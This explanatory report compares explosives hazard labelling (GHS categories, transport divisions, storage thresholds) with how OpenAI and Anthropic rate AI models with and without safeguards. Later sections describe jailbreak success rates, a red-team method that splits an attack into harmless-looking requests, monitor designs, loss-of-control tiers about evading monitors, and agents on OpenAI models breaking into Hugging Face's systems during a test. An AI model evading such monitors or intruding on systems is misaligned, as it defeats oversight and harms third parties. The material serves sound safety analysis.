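| 2B | Division 1.4 with a letter other than S, if they meet three conditions | exploding bomb, "Warning" | Fire or projection hazard |
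| 2C | 1.4S, if they meet the same three conditions | exclamation mark, "Warning" | Fire or projection hazard |

The three conditions for 2B and 2C are as follows:

1. The explosive does not detonate and disintegrate when it functions as intended.
2. It causes no "high hazard event" in test 6(a) or 6(b). Such an event occurs if the steel plate changes shape significantly, for instance because the explosion punches a hole or makes a large dent, or if most of the earth or sand around the package scatters at once. For 1.4S products without results from these tests, similar results from test 6(d) are enough.
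3. It does not need any protection beyond its primary packaging to prevent a high hazard event.

The third condition stops a maker from relying on the outer box. The maker can still rely on a strong inner container, because the explosive will be in it until use. This is a compromise between the two sides of the argument about intrinsic hazard, since packaging still counts, but only if a worker can expect to find it around the explosive.

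The first condition affects blasting detonators and oil well charges. These detonate when they work properly, so they go into 2A even if their packaging qualifies them for 1.4S. The worker who opens the carton now sees the word "Danger" and the exploding bomb symbol, whichever of the three transport codes the detonators were shipped under.

Category 1 includes mild explosives as well as powerful ones. It covers, for example, a newly made powder that nobody has assigned to a division and a mild product that someone has removed from an important inner container. No division applies to either in its present state. Additional statements can warn that a Category 1 explosive is, or may be, very sensitive.

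Unlike a substance, an article can be taken out of its primary packaging without moving to Category 1 if it was assigned its division without any primary packaging, or if the primary packaging did not reduce the explosive effect. The maker also has to consider whether other packing material, the spacing or the orientation of the articles affected the result. The exception makes physical sense because an article has a fixed charge in a fixed casing, while a powder can end up in a larger heap or a tighter container once it is out of its tub.

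### Two squibs with the same transport code

Suppose two makers each pack 40 squibs in a fibreboard box. Each squib holds half a gram of explosive in a metal body, and its primary packaging is a thin plastic bag. Neither design detonates and disintegrates when fired, and both boxes have qualified for 1.4S.

The first design needs its outer box. A squib vents hot gas from one end, and the gas can set off any squib in front of it. Cardboard dividers block the gas, so only one squib goes off in the single package test and the steel plate stays flat. Without the dividers, all 40 could go off together, and 20 g would explode instead of half a gram. We assume this larger explosion would leave a large dent in the plate.

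This squib fails the third condition because the dividers that prevent the high hazard event are not part of the primary packaging, so it goes into 2A. If a storekeeper also takes it out of its bag, it moves to Category 1. The exception for articles does not apply because the dividers affected the division, even though the thin bag did little to contain the explosion.

The second design has a thick body that holds most of the gas and releases the rest slowly. If one squib fires in a heap of others, its neighbours get warm but do not go off. The design meets all three conditions and goes into 2C. Neither the box nor the bag affects this result, so the squib stays in 2C when the mechanic takes it out of the bag.

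| Where the squib is | Needs the outer box | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| In the approved transport box | 1.4S | 1.4S |
| In its bag, on a shelf | 2A | 2C |
| Loose on a bench | 1 | 2C |

The GHS labels would therefore show a difference that the transport code does not. A 2A label on a 1.4S squib, if still there, would give Gillett's storekeeper reason to suspect that the original packaging mattered, but not proof, since an article can also be in 2A because it detonates when used.

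A 2C label would still not let the storekeeper use just any box. A small fragment that passes through cardboard in test 6(d) rules out group S, but it is not a high hazard event. So a 2C squib could be harmless to its neighbours and still throw a fragment through the wall of a thinner box. The shipper would have to check the classification for either design.

### Why the revision needed no new tests

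A maker who has classified an explosive for transport already has most of the information needed for its GHS category. The existing tests provide the division and compatibility group, and they also show the state of the steel plate and of the earth or sand around the package. The revised chapter reuses the last two results, which are signs of a mass explosion, to separate category 2A from 2B and 2C.

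The first condition concerns what the article is designed to do, which its maker should know. The third requires some judgement, because a test on a complete package does not show which layer prevented a high hazard event. In the first squib example, a flat steel plate would show that the package as a whole prevented one, but not that the dividers were responsible.

Evidence from other trials, such as a test of squibs in their bags alone, may settle which category applies. A maker without such evidence can accept 2A, which covers any product in Division 1.4 that does not meet the conditions for a milder category. An uncertain case therefore gets a more severe label, but no one has to fire more explosives. The old EU rule, by contrast, required testing when the packaging changed.

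The drawback is that 2A becomes very broad. A drum of hexanitrostilbene that detonates as a whole can have the same symbol, signal word and main statement as a 1.4S carton that confines a single detonator. A fire crew needs to tell them apart, so the transport division is still useful for unopened packages, though the GHS label is more useful to someone who has opened the package.

### Adoption outside the United Nations

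The GHS is not binding, and countries can adopt an older edition, so the revised categories have been slow to reach national law. In 2019, the EU updated CLP to follow the sixth and seventh editions, which used the transport divisions. The United States based its 2024 update of workplace labelling rules mainly on the seventh edition.

According to ChemLinked's *China GHS to Adopt New Mandatory Standard GB 30000.30 for Desensitized Explosives*, a general standard that took effect on 1 August 2025 adopts the eighth edition of the GHS, the last one before the explosives categories changed. It replaced a standard from 2009.

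The Chinese standard also adds a class for desensitized explosives, which have been wetted or diluted to suppress their explosive properties. They raise a similar problem to the squibs, although the protection is inside the container. A powder that is safe when wet can become explosive again if the water evaporates, so its classification depends on it staying wet.

Companies that sell in several countries may have to use the old and new schemes at the same time. The same 1.4S detonator, in the same carton, could have a "Warning" label in a country that follows the eighth edition and a "Danger" label in one that follows the ninth.

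### Storing explosives without their packaging

Storage rules have to cover larger quantities than a mechanic keeps on a bench. Britain's Explosives Regulations 2014 use four *hazard types*, from type 1 for a mass explosion to type 4 for a fire or slight explosion with only local effects. These resemble transport Divisions 1.1 to 1.4, but the type depends on the conditions in which the explosive is stored or manufactured, so the transport division alone is not enough to determine it.

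For explosives in their transport packaging, the hazard type will often match the division, but it can change when someone opens the boxes. Suppose a storekeeper tips the 50 detonators from a 1.4B carton into a metal drawer. They now touch one another, so one could set off the rest, and the contents of the drawer could be type 1 even though the carton was type 4. The hazard type and the quantity affect how far the store has to be from other buildings, so unpacking the detonators could make an existing store too close to them.

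The steel cupboard in Gillett's example would also count as part of the storage conditions, so a British assessment would have to consider it together with the squibs. The cupboard might protect the squibs from a small fire outside. But if many squibs went off together, it could hold in the gas until its doors or walls burst and produced fragments.

EU law on major accidents, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, uses a default instead of an individual assessment. Its first set of duties, which includes notifying the authorities and adopting a policy for preventing major accidents, applies to sites with at least 50 tonnes of Division 1.4 explosives or at least 10 tonnes of explosives from other divisions. Division 1.4 explosives that have been unpacked or repacked count towards the 10-tonne threshold unless the operator shows that the hazard still corresponds to Division 1.4. A site with 20 tonnes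 of Division 1.4 explosives in approved boxes would therefore be below its 50-tonne threshold. If the operator opened all the boxes and could not show that the hazard was unchanged, the site would have twice the 10 tonnes at which the duties begin.

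## How OpenAI and the EU Code of Practice separate capability from safeguards

A squib can have one code in its transport box and a more severe label on the workbench, because transport law rates it packed and the GHS rates it unpacked. In 2023 OpenAI similarly planned to rate its most advanced AI models both without their safeguards and with them. In 2025 it kept the rating without safeguards and replaced the other with a written report.

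### Two scores on one scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was a policy on catastrophic risks in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In each area a model could score low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a medium model would make attackers much more productive, perhaps twice as fast at key tasks, while a critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help.

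Testers were to run the same evaluations on each model without its safeguards, for a pre-mitigation score, and with them, for a post-mitigation score. The versions without safeguards included some that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question. For both scores, testers had to look for the worst case they knew of.

The two scores governed different decisions:

| Decision | Version scored | Rule |
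|---|---|---|
| How well to protect the model from theft | without safeguards | stronger security at high or critical |
| Whether to release it | with safeguards | medium or below |
| Whether to develop it further | with safeguards | high or below |

The release rule was a single sentence: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without OpenAI's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing, so security has to match what the model can do without safeguards. An ordinary customer uses the model through OpenAI's servers, where the safeguards apply.

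The weak point was the method for the second score. Suppose a model without safeguards solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks. OpenAI then trains it to refuse such requests, and the safeguarded version solves only 2, but the knowledge needed for the other 68 is still in the model. If an attacker finds a phrasing that gets past the refusals (a jailbreak), most of the lost ability comes back. OpenAI wanted testers to try the worst known case, which would include known jailbreaks, but they could not try jailbreaks that nobody had found yet.

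Other safeguards would not change the score. If OpenAI closes an account after its fifth harmful request, that could stop an attack that needs hundreds of answers, but a test of individual answers would not measure the effect. The 2023 policy also named restricting release to trusted parties as a potentially effective mitigation. The model gives trusted users the same answers, so rerunning the evaluations could not measure the benefit.

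### A capability level and a separate report

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the post-mitigation score. Its change log calls the old method "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model".

The rating now describes only what a model can do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. Because refusals are trained into the weights, this may require a separate variant of the model. Similarly, some authorities want a pin-driving device tested with its steel cap off before they exclude it from Class 1.

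OpenAI now uses two capability levels, High and Critical, and has removed the low and medium levels because it had not used them in practice. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also narrowed the areas it tracks to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

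OpenAI covers safeguards in a separate document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways a particular release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, presents the evidence that they work, and assesses the remaining risk. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and a threshold it must reach. For instance, expert attackers can try to break the refusals, and a test of account bans can measure how easily a banned user gets back in. The assessment can therefore include the ban after five requests, which the 2023 method could not.

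Before release, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI made the change partly because it expected that its models, without safeguards, would soon be capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models were too weak to do so, like small-arms cartridges, which need no protective packaging to qualify for 1.4S. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, says that safety will increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in place. OpenAI also wanted to make clear that reducing risk does not generally require making a model less capable.

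### What the new design gave up

The 2023 release rule had a fixed limit, even if the score behind it was unreliable. Under the 2025 rule, someone has to judge what "sufficiently" means. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, staff from across the company, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and may do so without the group, but the board of directors can reverse it.

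The framework gives examples of evidence, such as the time taken to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but does not set a maximum time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, supports the general direction of the misuse safeguards but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A company could publish its threshold together with its testing method, as the United Nations Manual does for explosives. If only the threshold were fixed, OpenAI could meet a limit of, for example, 1% successful attacks by choosing weak attackers.

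The safeguards OpenAI requires can also depend on its competitors, whereas the limits for 1.4S do not change when another manufacturer uses worse packaging. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when a comparable model is available without them. But if two developers each stay only slightly above the other's last standard, an exception by either could leave both far below where they started.

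The new design is closer to transport law than the old one in that it requires a new review when OpenAI significantly changes how it offers an existing model and the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Examples of such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. These decisions can remove safeguards that the earlier approval depended on, even though they don't immediately change the model, just as a new carton does not change the detonators.

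### Rating GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for the then-unreleased model. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the release began two days later.

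The rating meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. It described the model's ability, not how the product would respond to a request to attack a bank.

OpenAI began tightening its controls on Astra before it had settled the model's rating. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

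OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives more detail on the monitoring, which covered every use of Astra with tools:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step.
2. They pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
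3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. These measures protected against the model itself as well as outsiders. During a test in July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

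OpenAI released Astra with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* adds that access would later expand through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work.

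Both groups used a model rated Critical. Under the 2025 framework, the case for the general release has to rest largely on refusals and monitoring, while the case for the testers' version rests more on who the testers are, because OpenAI has given them access to abilities that it withholds from others. The two versions therefore have the same capability rating but different residual risks, which can be distinguished only by assessing each release.

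### How much the refusals add

Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations for cybersecurity, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the National CIO Review. The share that got through fell by almost four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

That is a large improvement for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

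1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. For Sol it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse every version of one request, while an attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly. The calculation still shows why OpenAI needs monitoring as well, since ten suspicious requests from one account are easier to notice than one.

The estimate is also roughly in line with the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Those figures come from developers' tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025, using inputs designed to override a model's instructions. The report describes how developers combine several layers of safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, and it recommends no single fix.

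Refusal rates and monitoring delays measure the safeguards, so they do not change the Critical rating. Under the 2025 framework, they belong in the Safeguards Report.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

For Critical models, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

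Astra reached it before a new version appeared. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to the April 2025 version by late November, so that version was probably still in force.

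In OpenAI's defence, the rule requires specified safeguards, not a new edition of the framework, and the company set stricter requirements in August. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet these requirements. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

The framework describes controls only for the High level, so an outsider can see that OpenAI went beyond them but has no published Critical standard with which to compare the result. A company that writes the standard while developing the model has an incentive to write one that the model can meet. Outside review could reduce this problem. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before release, but evaluating capabilities does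 not show whether the safeguards are adequate.

The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to rerun its hacking tests on the safeguarded model and get a medium score before release, whether Astra had first scored high or critical. That score would have depended on how hard the testers tried to break the refusals. Astra might have scored only high in 2023, because the definition of critical then referred to flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 definition refers to many hardened, real-world critical systems. However, a second route to critical, through novel attack strategies, is the same in both versions.

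By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluations of a model and its safeguards in research, before employees use the model for practical work, and again before outside release. In research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. In later stages, the model has more access, so its trained behaviour and the product's controls matter more. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, although the Critical label still describes the model alone.

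### Pairing risks with controls

An outside assessment shows what a tighter link between the two reports would require. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency.

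Their method uses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator*, such as a model's success on hacking tasks, measures how dangerous the model is. A *key control indicator*, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard stops, measures how well the safeguard works. The two form an if-then rule. If the model solves more than a certain share of the tasks, the safeguards must stop at least a certain share of the attacks.

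Such a pair is useful only if someone can show why the second number is high enough for the first. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to first set a *risk tolerance*, the maximum probability and severity of harm they will accept, and then use a risk model to show that meeting the control threshold keeps the residual risk below that tolerance.

As a simplified example, suppose a company will accept at most one successful major attack in 100 years from users of its model. It expects 20 serious attempts a year and judges that a tenth of them would succeed if the model helped fully. Without safeguards, that would mean two successful attacks a year, or 200 in a century, so the safeguards would have to stop 199 of those 200, or 99.5%. If the company expected only two attempts a year, stopping 95% would be enough. The right control threshold therefore depends on attackers as well as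 on the model's capability.

Nobody can estimate these inputs for AI with much confidence, so caution about precise thresholds is fair. But an estimate that others can examine lets reviewers see exactly where they disagree. Without one, one reviewer could take "sufficiently minimize" to mean 95% and another 99.5% without either knowing about the difference.

OpenAI's framework has parts of this structure. It commits the company to choosing an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard and assessing the residual risk, but it gives no figures for either. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such inputs, companies may be unable to show that their thresholds and safeguards match the risk.

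OpenAI scored 33% overall, behind Anthropic at 34% and above the median of 18%. It scored 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance and the paired indicators, and this was the highest of the twelve companies. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion in this part would still score only 39%, so the shortfall is common to the industry.

These scores measure what companies promise in their policies, not what they do or how well it works, so a company with strong internal practice and a short policy would score badly. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. But readers can easily check a published policy for missing thresholds, and the finding about risk tolerance does not depend much on how generous the scorers were.

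### Where European rules look at the model

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that stems from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

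Adding or removing a safeguard, such as a classifier, does not change how much compute was used to train the model. The presumption relies on a crude measure of capability, since a better training method can produce a stronger model with less compute. But a developer can calculate training compute before testing the model, and can often predict it before training starts. A developer may also contest the presumption.

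According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common limits based on perplexity and other evaluations. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. It is a more direct measure of ability than computing power, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

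Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories normally sort each risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company meets the Code, and also serves as its policy under a Californian law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said its approach was still based on the Preparedness Framework. The new document's top two tiers for cyberattacks repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Astra would therefore be in Tier 3, with or without its safeguards.

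The similar wording is slightly odd, because the two documents set different thresholds for harm. The Governance Framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI had calculated each capability level from the harm it wanted to prevent, a financial threshold at least a hundred times lower would probably have led to a lower capability level. The same level could still be right for both if any model below it were too weak to cause even the smaller harm, but showing that would take the kind of argument Stelling and colleagues ask for.

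### Risks that do not fit a capability tier

Two of the four risks in the Governance Framework are harder to rate separately from the safeguards. The first is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, because the danger depends partly on how people use the product. OpenAI has not set tiers for this risk, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can reveal a campaign when linked accounts send ten thousand similar messages, each of which might look harmless in a test.

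The second risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI's tiers for this risk are mostly exploratory. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it has escaped human control.

These definitions describe the model's ability relative to the safeguard. If OpenAI builds a better monitor, the same model may no longer be able to evade it and could drop a tier, although its weights have not changed. Similarly, under the 2023 framework, a model could receive a critical score if it was able to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems "under current prevailing security". Better security could lower that score, even though the score was supposed to exclude safeguards.

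For these risks, even a rating without safeguards would have to name the safeguards testers measured the model against. The same applies to the shaped charge that pierced PHMSA's steel pipe, because "can pierce the container" means little unless the wall is specified.

### Accepting the risk, and when to decide again

Safeguards count when a developer decides whether to accept the risk. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model unless further measures reduce the risk enough. The description of this decision gives no maximum probability of harm.

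OpenAI also allows a margin for error when it assesses capability. It has treated a model as having reached a new threshold when it could not rule that out. This protects against tests that underestimate the model, but tests that overestimate how well a classifier works require a separate margin.

For each model that it accepts, OpenAI records a justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The Code likewise requires signatories to update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to believe that the justification has been seriously undermined. What they have to reassess depends on what changed:

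| Change | Capability tier | Decision to accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that defeats the refusals spreads online | stays the same | needs a new assessment |
| The developer removes a classifier | stays the same | needs a new assessment |
| Further training makes the model better at hacking | may rise | needs a new assessment |
| The model becomes part of a product with new tools | may rise | may need a new assessment |

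The last row is the hardest to judge. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. The company described them as built on existing model and agent capabilities, which suggests that the capability tier would stay the same. But a monitor tested on short conversations may perform differently on an agent that runs for weeks, so OpenAI could need new evidence about the safeguards even if it hasn't retrained the model.

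## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable is Anthropic's version for the general public, and Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for users Anthropic has vetted. The pair is the closest AI counterpart to the blasting detonator, which can be classified as 1.1B, 1.4B or 1.4S depending on its carton. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra with different safeguards for different users, but under a single name.

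Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. With each pair it published a *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's tests and safeguards. According to these reports, the two versions in each pair have the same weights.

### What each version allows

Fable has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), and the development of frontier AI. The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. A small detector checks the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it.

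In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead of Fable, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they opt in to switching models.

Fable 5 blocked offensive hacking and work that could serve attack or defence. Fable 5.1 allows one task of the second kind, searching source code for security flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source.

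Anthropic released Mythos 5 without these blocks to a small number of partners, who were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and worked with the US government on the release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards for users who pass its life sciences checks, and planned to do the same for cybersecurity soon afterwards. The news site tbreak reported that only a set of US organisations had access at launch. The name Mythos 5.1 seems to cover more than one set of safeguards, since a vetted biologist doesn't need the hacking abilities.

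Mythos also has a safeguard, because Anthropic trained it to refuse many harmful requests. For some tests, Anthropic used a third, "helpful-only" version without that training.

| Version | Trained to refuse | Additional classifiers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | no, though it occasionally still refuses | none | testers |
| Mythos | yes | relaxed in certain fields | vetted people and organisations |
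| Fable | yes | all | general public |

Business customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The protection comes partly from the product itself, which tightly limits what anyone can do with the model.

### Hacking tests without the classifiers

Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos with the safeguards off, because it considered the underlying ability most relevant to its risk assessment. In one test, the model received a collection of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and had to turn one into a working attack that read a secret and copied it elsewhere. In 250 attempts each, Mythos 5 succeeded 221 times (88.4%) and Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times (98%). Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8% of the time. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox,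 so the scores overstate how often these attacks would work on a real user's computer.

A second test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and divided each attack into 16 steps. On average, Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model took over a weakly protected company network in six of ten attempts, but never completed its attack on a similar network with some basic defences. Neither network had staff trying to stop the attack.

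Anthropic nevertheless put both Mythos models in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk. The upper tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself and to develop new methods of attack. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to that tier but had not yet shown new methods of attack.

### How well the classifiers hold

Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable. It argued that the classifiers trigger so consistently that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. In the Chrome test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

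A rough calculation supports this for someone who makes no effort to evade them. Suppose the classifiers catch the same share of Firefox attacks, and that every attack they catch succeeds as often as with Opus 4.8. The overall success rate is then

(407/410) × 8.8% + (3/410) × 88.4% ≈ 9.4%

which is close to the 8.8% for Opus 4.8 alone. But if an attacker found a way to get half of the attempts past the classifiers, the rate would rise to about 49%. The classifiers also took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt in the Chrome test, so Fable could do some of the work before Opus 4.8 took over.

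Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The Firefox result suggests only that it fails most of them.

Fable's rating as a product therefore depends on how well the classifiers resist deliberate attack. Anthropic and several outside groups tested this.

| Test | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker with up to 400 turns | Fable 5 | completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
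| Public contest, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's | two jailbreaks for single tasks, none that worked generally |
| Private contest, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | no jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute, a few days | Fable 5 | a jailbreak for single questions within hours, later extended to some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours | Fable 5.1 | four working attacks, all with help from a second model |

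The contests produced the largest numbers but were not the hardest tests. Unlike a real attacker, contestants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked. The public contest also used a different model from Fable, with safeguards that Anthropic acknowledged were similar but not identical to Fable's.

The institute's result deserves more weight. Its experts made progress quickly, although they could not reliably complete a long attack in the time they had, and they were still working when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be perfect. It planned to update them quickly if anyone published a general jailbreak.

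Testers at Trajectory Labs, a security testing company, found a different weakness by dividing an attack into small requests that each looked educational or defensive. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. A weaker model then supplied the critical steps that turned the pieces into an attack. Anthropic expected that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, which would mean Fable added little to these attacks, but Anthropic did not report a test of the weaker model alone. A classifier on a single product cannot fully prevent this approach, because part of the attack happens elsewhere.

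### A change of label between the two cards

Anthropic also tested how often the models respond harmlessly to harmful requests in 16 areas, such as violence and illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation) and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. The share of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, with no change to the model's weights.

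For these scores, Anthropic tested Fable 5 in June with its classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 active. In September it tested Fable 5.1 without the additional production safeguards, and treated the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as interchangeable for most of that part of the card. So "Fable" refers to the protected product in one table and to the model with at most a system prompt in the other, whereas the code 1.4S always refers to the explosive as packaged.

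### CB-1, CB-2 and uplift

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing a new type of weapon.

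Anthropic treated both Mythos models as having CB-1 capabilities, although it found this hard to establish with full confidence. It judged that neither had reached CB-2, but in June it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The two June statements are compatible because CB-2 concerns replacing experts, not speeding up their work. Suppose a state laboratory already employs the specialists it needs and has a 10% chance of success. A model that raised that chance to 15% would increase it by half without replacing anyone. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances in this way.

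The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the teams without one outscored all three. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If 16 hours is two working days, the teams were about 36 times as fast.

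However, reviewers rarely found Mythos 5's ideas new, and the model often carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In another trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses kept the model below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

With six teams, one different result could have changed the conclusion. The conclusion did partly change in September, when five teams used Mythos 5.1 on a similar task and those with specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Experts who tried to misuse the model rated its help with biology at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is comparable to a world-leading expert.

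That rating came from the helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspected was somewhat worse at scientific reasoning than the released model. The training that removes a model's refusals can also affect its other abilities, so testing the helpful-only version may understate the danger, even though removing a safeguard normally shows testers the worst case.

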